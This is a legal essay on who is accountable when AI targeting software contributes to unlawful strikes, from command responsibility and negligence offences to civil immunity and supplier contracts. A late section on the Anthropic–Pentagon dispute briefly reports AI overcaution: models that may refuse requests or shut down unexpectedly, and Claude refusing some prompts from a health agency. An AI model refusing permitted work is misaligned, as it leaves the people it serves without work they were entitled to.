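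Some lawyers therefore propose treating the machine as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, since a commander can direct the weapon, limit it to an area or withdraw it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, including cruise missiles, which nobody regards as subordinates. The ICC's signs of effective control include powers to promote, discipline and investigate, which make sense only between people. Training also assumes that a soldier has common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment deters soldiers but not machines.

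Spadaro's second objection is more damaging. A commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no such state of mind. A human operator who made an honest mistake committed no crime either, so treating her as the subordinate does not make the commander liable. In the warehouse example, the major honestly believed the score, so her general is not liable as her commander, even if the general should have known that the program was unreliable.

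Spadaro still finds the doctrine useful for working out what superiors must do before anything goes wrong. Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, takes a similar approach in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He argues that commanders at every level must be able to understand a weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict where and how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. They must also seek out reasonably available information, so they cannot simply accept a subordinate's assurance that a system works. These duties suit targeting software well. A commander who neglects them may have failed as a commander, but he is criminally responsible under Article 28 only if his forces commit a crime.

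### "Necessary and reasonable measures" after Bemba

If an officer commits a crime, for instance by approving a strike on a building he knows is a school, the court has to decide whether his superior did enough to prevent or punish it. The main authority is the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. ICC trial judges convicted him in 2016 for failing to stop the crimes, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two.

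The majority held that a commander does not have to take every measure available. He may consider the effect on his operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must say specifically what he should have done at the time, and must not simply compare the crimes with a list of things he could have done. The majority thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits Bemba faced because he was in another country, and that they had not dealt properly with evidence that he had written to the Central African authorities asking for an investigation.

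Under this approach, a prosecutor would have to name a specific measure that an admiral should have taken, such as ordering officers to re-check every building whose file was more than two years old. Arguing that he should have "ensured human control" of a targeting program would not be enough. She would also have to show that he had the power to order the measure and reason to think it was needed. The head of CENTCOM, for example, had the power to refuse strikes based on unverified entries.

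The majority's test is whether a measure could reasonably be expected to work. A memorandum reminding staff to "verify AI outputs" fails that test if the general who sends it also demands a pace that makes verification impossible. The test therefore addresses critics' fair concern that, in a war run from headquarters, the ruling lets distant commanders escape responsibility with token gestures.

### Heller and Bo on the responsibility gap

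Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, was an early warning that fully autonomous weapons could leave victims with nobody to hold accountable under criminal or civil law. Nathan Wood (2024) replies that at least one person will almost always be clearly responsible for deciding to deploy such a weapon. Wood is right about responsibility for the decision, but prosecutors may still be unable to prove the state of mind that would make the deployment a crime.

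The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that there is a gap in criminal responsibility but denies that it counts against autonomous weapons. Nobody is criminally responsible either when a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier shoots at a car that he honestly believes is a tank. In Heller's view, the gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when human soldiers fight. He expects the gap to shrink because machines should eventually make fewer identification errors.

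Whether the accountability gap shrinks depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose that human soldiers wrongly attack 20 civilian buildings and courts can convict somebody in five of those cases, while machines doing the same work wrongly attack ten and courts can convict nobody. The number of attacks for which nobody can be convicted falls from 15 to ten, but their share rises from three-quarters to all of them. Heller's argument is persuasive if the measure is the number, and sparing ten buildings is a large benefit. The share matters to the survivors, and to anyone who thinks that fear of prosecution keeps forces careful.

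Marta Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. Drawing on the idea of distributed agency, she argues that armed forces mostly use AI in combination with people, so nobody can count the two kinds of error separately. An officer's mistake may be the inevitable result of faults elsewhere in the system. Reliable figures on human targeting errors are also lacking. Bo agrees that courts rarely punish mistakes in war, but she objects to treating this as inevitable. Calling a failure a "mistake" can obscure the fact that an institution could have prevented it, while everyone involved finds a reason to think somebody else was at fault.

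Bo expects prosecutions to shift from people who launch attacks to people who fail to supervise, and from intent to foreseeable risk. She also thinks courts may have to reconsider what counts as an act and how to prove causation when an engineer's choice and a civilian's death are years apart. She gives no draft of the revised rules, so it is hard to tell how many more people courts would convict under them.

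In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers is a question of evidence. In his view, a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. He argues that psychologists have studied human error in enough detail to support a comparison, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He concedes that Lavender and Gospel give significant cause for concern, but says that software that helps soldiers find lawful targets more accurately would be desirable. He does not return to criminal responsibility in the reply.

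Bo's argument is the stronger one for decision-support software. The warehouse strike resulted from the combination of an old folder, a lower cut-off and a hidden comment, not from a failure to recognise a building that a better camera would have corrected. Comparing one soldier with one machine leaves out all three factors. But Bo's account of how errors arise does not show that anybody involved deserves a criminal conviction.

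### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy make the most ambitious proposal for decision-support software. Courts would treat it as a "digital subordinate", which its superiors must train, monitor and stop when it goes wrong. Since a program cannot be disciplined, the duty to discipline would concern the people behind it. Developers, operators and procurement officers would count as commanders of the layers they control, and all could be liable for what they should have known. Scharf and Bazzy believe courts could do this without a new treaty.

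Spadaro's objections apply to this proposal too, and calling a procurement officer a commander adds another problem, because he usually commands nobody who takes part in an attack. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The reason for this rule is that people should be able to know in advance what they can go to prison for. That reason applies to forms of participation as well as to the crimes themselves, although a court might decide that the rule covers only the crimes.

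Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to treat the program as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people around it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges found him guilty as an accessory under the rule on groups with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy conclude that a commander or developer who knowingly relies on a system with serious risks could be guilty in the same way, even without intending any particular death.

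Katanga's case is a poor analogy for the warehouse case. His militia meant to kill civilians at Bogoro, and he knew it. The people who nominated the warehouse wanted to destroy missiles, and a program has no purpose that anyone could share. Scharf and Bazzy sometimes extend accessory liability to people who "should have known", but Article 25 requires knowledge. They also hope their approach will remove the incentive to stay ignorant of a system's faults. A rule based on knowledge creates that incentive, because an official who never orders a test never learns that the program confuses aid depots with missile stores.

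Scharf and Bazzy are more convincing when they reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. Some of its supporters rely on the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine that members of a criminal plan are responsible for the foreseeable crimes of other members. Even that doctrine requires foresight, and the Cambodian war crimes court refused to apply it because it found no basis for it in the law of the 1970s.

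### Discipline and lesser offences

Military law has offences that need much less proof. Under US law, a service member is guilty of dereliction of duty if she had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and neglected it. The maximum sentence is three months' confinement for simple neglect and eighteen months if the neglect leads to death or serious injury. Negligent homicide is also an offence. A commander can also reprimand an officer or remove her from her post without a trial. Laura Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of such administrative accountability "overlooked".

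Military discipline can lead to sanctions where war crimes law does not. After an American aircraft destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 service members, including a general. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

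Junior staff are more often charged with these offences because their duties are easier to state. An analyst's checklist may require a photograph less than 30 days old, which makes compliance easy to check, but a general has no such rule for how many targets a day are too many. The officer who decides on discipline may also have set the pace of targeting.

Even without software, punishing an operator can leave other failures unaddressed. In April 2002, Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at night near Kandahar, killing four. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise, but controllers had told Schmidt to hold fire. He said he had acted in self-defence. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter, then reprimanded him for dereliction of duty and fined him about $5,700. Schmidt was partly at fault, but punishing him did not address the failure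 to tell the pilots about the exercise.

### Would a negligence offence close the gap?

Governments could create a more serious offence for causing civilian deaths through negligence in targeting. In Germany, commanders who negligently fail to supervise their subordinates already face up to three years in prison, but only if a subordinate commits an international crime. A new offence could drop that condition.

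A negligence offence would cover the colonel if he lowered the cut-off without reading a test report that showed the danger, and the major if she had a free hour and never opened the folder. But negligence means falling below the standard that a reasonable person in the same job would meet. If everyone who worked on the warehouse file met that standard, nobody could be convicted of the offence, and the organisational gap would remain.

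Imprisoning people for negligence can seem unfair because they did not choose to do wrong, and prison is a heavy penalty for failing to notice something. Most legal systems accept this penalty for drivers and doctors whose carelessness kills, because they could have paid attention. The comparison is weaker in war, where soldiers may have seconds to decide while under fire, and nobody yet knows how a reasonable officer would respond to an AI system's score of 0.84. An offence of ordinary negligence would probably lead to the conviction of many exhausted junior officers.

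A narrower offence would be easier to defend. It could require gross negligence and apply only to people who had time to think and power over the system: those who adopt a program, set its cut-off, fix the daily number of targets or dismiss its warnings. They work in offices, often weeks before a strike, so battlefield pressure is a weak excuse. Nobody would be criminally liable for some deaths, but holding the state responsible is a better way to handle those cases than lowering the standard for conviction.

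### The accused and the software's evidence

Article 66 of the Rome Statute presumes the accused innocent and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Article 67 entitles the accused to time and facilities to prepare, to question prosecution witnesses, and to see evidence held by the prosecution that may help to clear her. She also cannot be required to prove her innocence. In an AI case, the prosecution therefore cannot argue that an officer must have been careless because the program was right 99 times out of 100.

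The major's defence would need the full record of her approval, the program's test results, and an expert who can explain them. The force or its supplier holds the records and results and may want to keep them secret. In 2008 the ICC halted Lubanga's trial for months because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents in confidence and could not disclose them, although they might have helped the defence. In US courts martial, the government can sometimes substitute a summary for classified evidence, and the judge can dismiss the charges if the trial would otherwise be unfair. A state may therefore have to disclose secret evidence or abandon the prosecution.

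Defendants can be wrongly convicted when they cannot challenge computer evidence. In Britain, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases based on Horizon, an accounting system that could show money missing when it was not. English law presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had no access to the records of known faults. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. A log showing that a warning appeared on the major's screen could be wrong in the same way, so she should be able to test it.

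The evidence also tends to implicate the last person in the chain. The major's name is on the approval with an exact time, just before the deaths, while the colonel's decision is in the minutes of a meeting twelve days earlier. Bo cites research that found aviation accident investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying, a pattern Elish called a moral crumple zone. A prosecutor can guard against this by finding out who set the cut-off, the pace and the screen layout before deciding whom to charge. If the major is charged anyway, her lawyer should be able to call the colonel as a witness.

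## Civil courts, secrecy and the companies that supply the software

The major will face a criminal court only if a prosecutor brings charges, but a civil claim doesn't require a prosecutor. A civil court can also order the other side to produce documents and answer questions under oath, which may matter more than damages to relatives who want to know who made the decision.

Suppose US forces carried out the warehouse strike. The widow of one of the aid workers lives in the country where he died. She goes to a US federal court and sues the United States, the major and the company that supplied the program.

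| Barrier | Whom it protects | Effect on her case |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign immunity | The United States | Ends the claim |
| Westfall Act | Individual officers | Turns the claim into one against the United States, where immunity ends it |
| Political question doctrine | Mainly the government | Ends the claim |
| State secrets privilege | The government's secrets, whoever the defendant is | Withholds evidence, and sometimes ends the claim |
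| Government contractor defence | Companies | Ends the claim if the company proves certain facts |

### Suing the government and its officers

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it excluded claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in time of war and claims arising in a foreign country. Either exclusion would defeat the widow's claim. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that the foreign-country exclusion applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials planned the act in the United States. She therefore could not avoid that exclusion by showing that the mistake happened at a desk in Florida.

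American courts once held military officers personally liable. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that a navy captain named Little had to pay damages for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed orders. The Westfall Act of 1988 ended most of this liability. If the attorney general certifies that an officer was doing her job, the United States replaces her as the defendant and then claims sovereign immunity.

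The closest precedent concerns the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California ruled that a force owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it attacks in authorised combat, even if it chooses its target foolishly. The court gave the companies the same protection. The case ended without a trial of whether the crew or the system was at fault.

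The political question doctrine keeps courts out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. By the time their case reached the full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, they wanted declarations that the officials' statements were false and that international law required compensation. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the court dismissed the case because it would have had to decide whether the factory was a proper target.

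Under El-Shifa, the widow would struggle to argue that she is challenging an old database entry and not the wisdom of an attack, since the entry matters only if the building was the wrong target. Relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen in 2012 sought no money, only a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The same appeals court dismissed their case, *Jaber v. United States*, in 2017.

### Evidence the government will not release

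The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The justices let the government withhold the report without reading it themselves. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

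In principle, the claim continues without the secret evidence, as in Reynolds, where the widows settled. But a court may dismiss the whole case if it thinks any trial would expose secrets. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA detained in a case of mistaken identity, lost his American claim this way in 2007. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California, by six votes to five, dismissed a similar case against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights for CIA prisoners. The government had intervened before the company answered the complaint, so suing a private supplier does not avoid the privilege.

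Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 offers an alternative to dismissal. A judge can examine the secret evidence while a security-cleared "special advocate" argues for the claimant, who is not allowed to see it. This is a serious departure from a fair hearing, because the widow could not tell the advocate which parts of the evidence were wrong. But a judge could at least decide whether the force had been at fault.

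### Suing the company

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The defence generally does not cover a stock model or a feature that was not in the specifications.

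In the warehouse case, the company could argue that the colonel approved the lower cut-off. That might defeat the widow's claim, but the company would have to prove it, and its evidence would identify the colonel as the person who gave approval. If the company designed the screen and no specification covered where comments should appear, Boyle would probably not protect the company from a claim over the hidden tab containing the analyst's comment.

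In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to limit contractors' protection further. In 2016, a Taliban operative employed under a Fluor contract built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army blamed Fluor mainly for failing to supervise him. A lower court barred an injured soldier's claim because it arose from combat activities under military command. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, rejected that blanket rule because the exclusion for combatant activities protects the government's decisions, and Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions.

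The ruling might help the widow if the supplier had promised an alert for old files and never built it. The company would still argue that the strike was the military's decision, as Koohi suggests, and that the officers would have ignored an alert. Nobody has tested these arguments on targeting software since Hencely.

Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their policies. Those steps would burden a government at war, but they are also the most likely way for a family to learn who made the decision, because a company facing a large judgment has a reason to find the responsible officers and the money to look for them.

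### The Kunduz claims and Israel's combat exemption

German courts examined the evidence about a commander's decision much more closely. Two relatives of people killed at Kunduz in 2009 sued Germany for a total of 90,000 euros. The regional court in Bonn watched infrared video from the aircraft before ruling in 2013 that Colonel Klein had not culpably breached his official duties.

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the final appeal in 2016 for two reasons. It held that Germany's law on compensation for officials' wrongs did not cover combat abroad, and that Klein had in any case done what he could to establish whether civilians were present. The judges also worried that liability could limit Germany's ability to take part in alliances. In 2020 the Constitutional Court doubted the first reason but left the judgment in place because of the second.

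The relatives lost at every level, but unlike the plaintiffs in Koohi or Jaber, they obtained a ruling on whether a named commander had taken enough care. One can disagree with the ruling, but in it the judges explained what he knew and why they thought that sufficient.

Israeli law exempts the state from liability for a "combat action". Parliament widened the definition in 2002 and again in 2012, when it also allowed the state to seek an early ruling on the exemption. Since 2014 a separate rule has barred most claims by residents of Gaza, whether or not they concern a combat action, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2022. A claim dismissed early on either ground produces no evidence about how Gospel or Lavender contributed to a strike.

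### Payment, remedy and truth

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy for violations. Non-binding principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 extend the idea to serious violations of IHL. They treat money as only one part of reparation. Other parts include establishing the facts, disclosing them publicly as far as the victims' safety allows, and a public apology that accepts responsibility.

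A right to the truth has weaker support. Additional Protocol I recognises families' right to know what happened to their relatives, which mainly concerns the missing and the dead. No treaty gives a widow an express right to the name of the officer who approved an air strike. Courts have instead drawn related rights from the duty to investigate, which the European Court applied in *Hanan v. Germany*.

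El-Masri's case shows that a court's finding can give the victim and the public an account of what happened. Five years after American judges dismissed his claim, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia, whose officers had handed him to the CIA. It awarded him 60,000 euros and publicly set out the facts, which it said both he and the public had a right to know. But the judgment bound Macedonia, not the United States, and did not identify every American involved.

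Governments often prefer to pay without admitting anything. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians harmed by US operations. According to the Jaber family, a Yemeni security official gave one of them a bag containing $100,000 in US banknotes. No document explained who had authorised the strike or why.

Voluntary payments can reach a family within weeks, when it may need money for a funeral or hospital care, and it would be cruel to delay them until an inquiry ends. But an official can approve a payment knowing little more than that US forces killed a civilian, so nobody has to ask who lowered the cut-off.

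### What suppliers promise and what they control

A contract for targeting software has to cover at least data, configuration, updates and use. The armed force normally supplies the data and decides how to use the results. A platform company connects the databases and designs the screens, and another company may supply the language model inside the platform. Configuration, which includes settings such as the cut-off, is the most likely of the four to have no clearly responsible party.

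International law leaves many of a supplier's duties to be set by contract. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that only the state that uses a product, not the company that makes it, has a duty under that law to ensure that it complies. They criticise Britain's Ministry of Defence for devoting almost 50 paragraphs of its AI policy to ethics and three to law. They recommend that the ministry work out what its legal obligations require and tell suppliers early, before companies spend years building something that armed forces cannot lawfully use.

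Companies emphasise what they do not control, as Palantir did when it denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. The most detailed public account of how control is divided between a supplier and the government concerns Anthropic. It appears in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and relies largely on an Anthropic executive's declaration, which the government did not rebut.

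Anthropic delivers its government model, Claude Gov, to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before use. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring function assigns to them, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one.

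This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic could not have watched or stopped a particular strike. It also makes some excuses for missing evidence less convincing. A fixed model is easier to preserve than one that changes daily. If the risk scores still exist, an investigator should ask the government or its contractors for them, not Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

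In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email of 15 January 2026 that the company's proposals reflected how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. The company did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous killing. Amodei also offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

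Defense Secretary Hegseth saw the restrictions as an attempt "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, he announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a memorandum dated 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and described the risk of operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

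Michael later explained the first allegation. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She held that the statute Hegseth had used was about sabotage and covert interference, and that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

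The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one on 25 September. (The case title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.) According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

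Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

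### Whether a supplier shares the decision

The two rulings concern whether the government could exclude a supplier. Neither addresses who would be responsible for an unlawful strike, though the facts help answer that question.

A company whose contract forbids autonomous attacks has helped decide what the military may do with its product, but such a general restriction does not select a target. An officer still decides whether to strike the warehouse by the means that remain. Anthropic's two restrictions also did not forbid software that recommends targets to people, so they would not have prevented the use of Claude described in reports on Iran.

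The telephone call that Michael described would be different, because an executive who granted an officer an exception for one attack would be approving a particular use, perhaps while knowing much less about the target than the officer. An inquiry would need the executive's name and a record of the call. If the military wants sole responsibility for its decisions, it has good reason to refuse such an arrangement.

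Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a broader case for the government, arguing that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That concern is reasonable even when the company cannot disable the model remotely, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a US health agency. But testing can find many such refusals in advance, and the military can buy from another supplier.

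A supplier that cannot see how its software is used takes no part in approving individual uses, but it may still be responsible for what it knew when it delivered the product. If its tests showed that the program confused aid depots with missile stores, it could have warned the buyer without seeing the warehouse file. A written warning would help the company under Boyle and would show that someone in the armed force had been told of the problem.

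### Routes to company liability

Product liability is the widow's most direct route, because she would have to show only that the program was defective and that the defect caused the strike, not that the company intended to kill anyone. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It lets a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. This would considerably help a claimant without access to the logs, but EU law probably would not govern a claim over an American strike outside Europe.

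Complicity requires more knowledge. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals used to make mustard gas, and another Dutch court later ordered him to compensate victims. Van Anraat knew what his product was for, as did the poison-gas supplier Bruno Tesch. Complicity would be harder to prove against a company that knows only that its program makes mistakes.

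Export controls work before any harm occurs. A government can refuse a licence if it expects a foreign buyer to misuse a product, and outsiders can sometimes challenge its decision. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered a halt to exports of F-35 parts to Israel, although the Supreme Court later returned the decision to the government. But a licence dispute does not compensate the widow of someone killed in a strike or tell her who approved it. Export controls also do not apply when an American company supplies American forces at home, because nothing is exported.

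Procurement terms are probably more useful. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* proposes building a "responsibility matrix" into each system's logs, linking every stage of the system's life to identifiable people or teams. A contract could further require the supplier to keep each deployed version, disclose known faults, and let investigators test the model and question its engineers. The widow could not normally enforce those terms herself, so the contract should also give an inspector general or another body outside the purchasing office the right of access.

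### The case for immunity

Immunity has a serious purpose, because commanders who fear lawsuits may hesitate when delay would kill their own soldiers, and an enemy could use a civil claim to search for secrets. Jurors would also judge a commander's decision already knowing how the attack turned out. For companies, the argument for immunity is partly about price. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices after Hencely. In Boyle, the Court had relied on the same concern, that the government would end up paying for its suppliers' liability.

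Critics can answer that bad software already harms the public, and that most of the harm falls on the people killed and their families. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted in Hencely that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for companies that tested atomic weapons. In 2008 the Pentagon warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own actions.

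These arguments support protecting a company that built what the military ordered and disclosed the dangers. They apply much less to a company that hid a test result or failed to deliver a promised safeguard.

Congress could also narrow the government's own immunity without exposing it to large awards. Congress could still bar damages for combat but let a judge with access to classified evidence declare whether the force took feasible precautions and, if not, which office failed. The Jaber family asked for less than that, only a declaration that the strike was unlawful.
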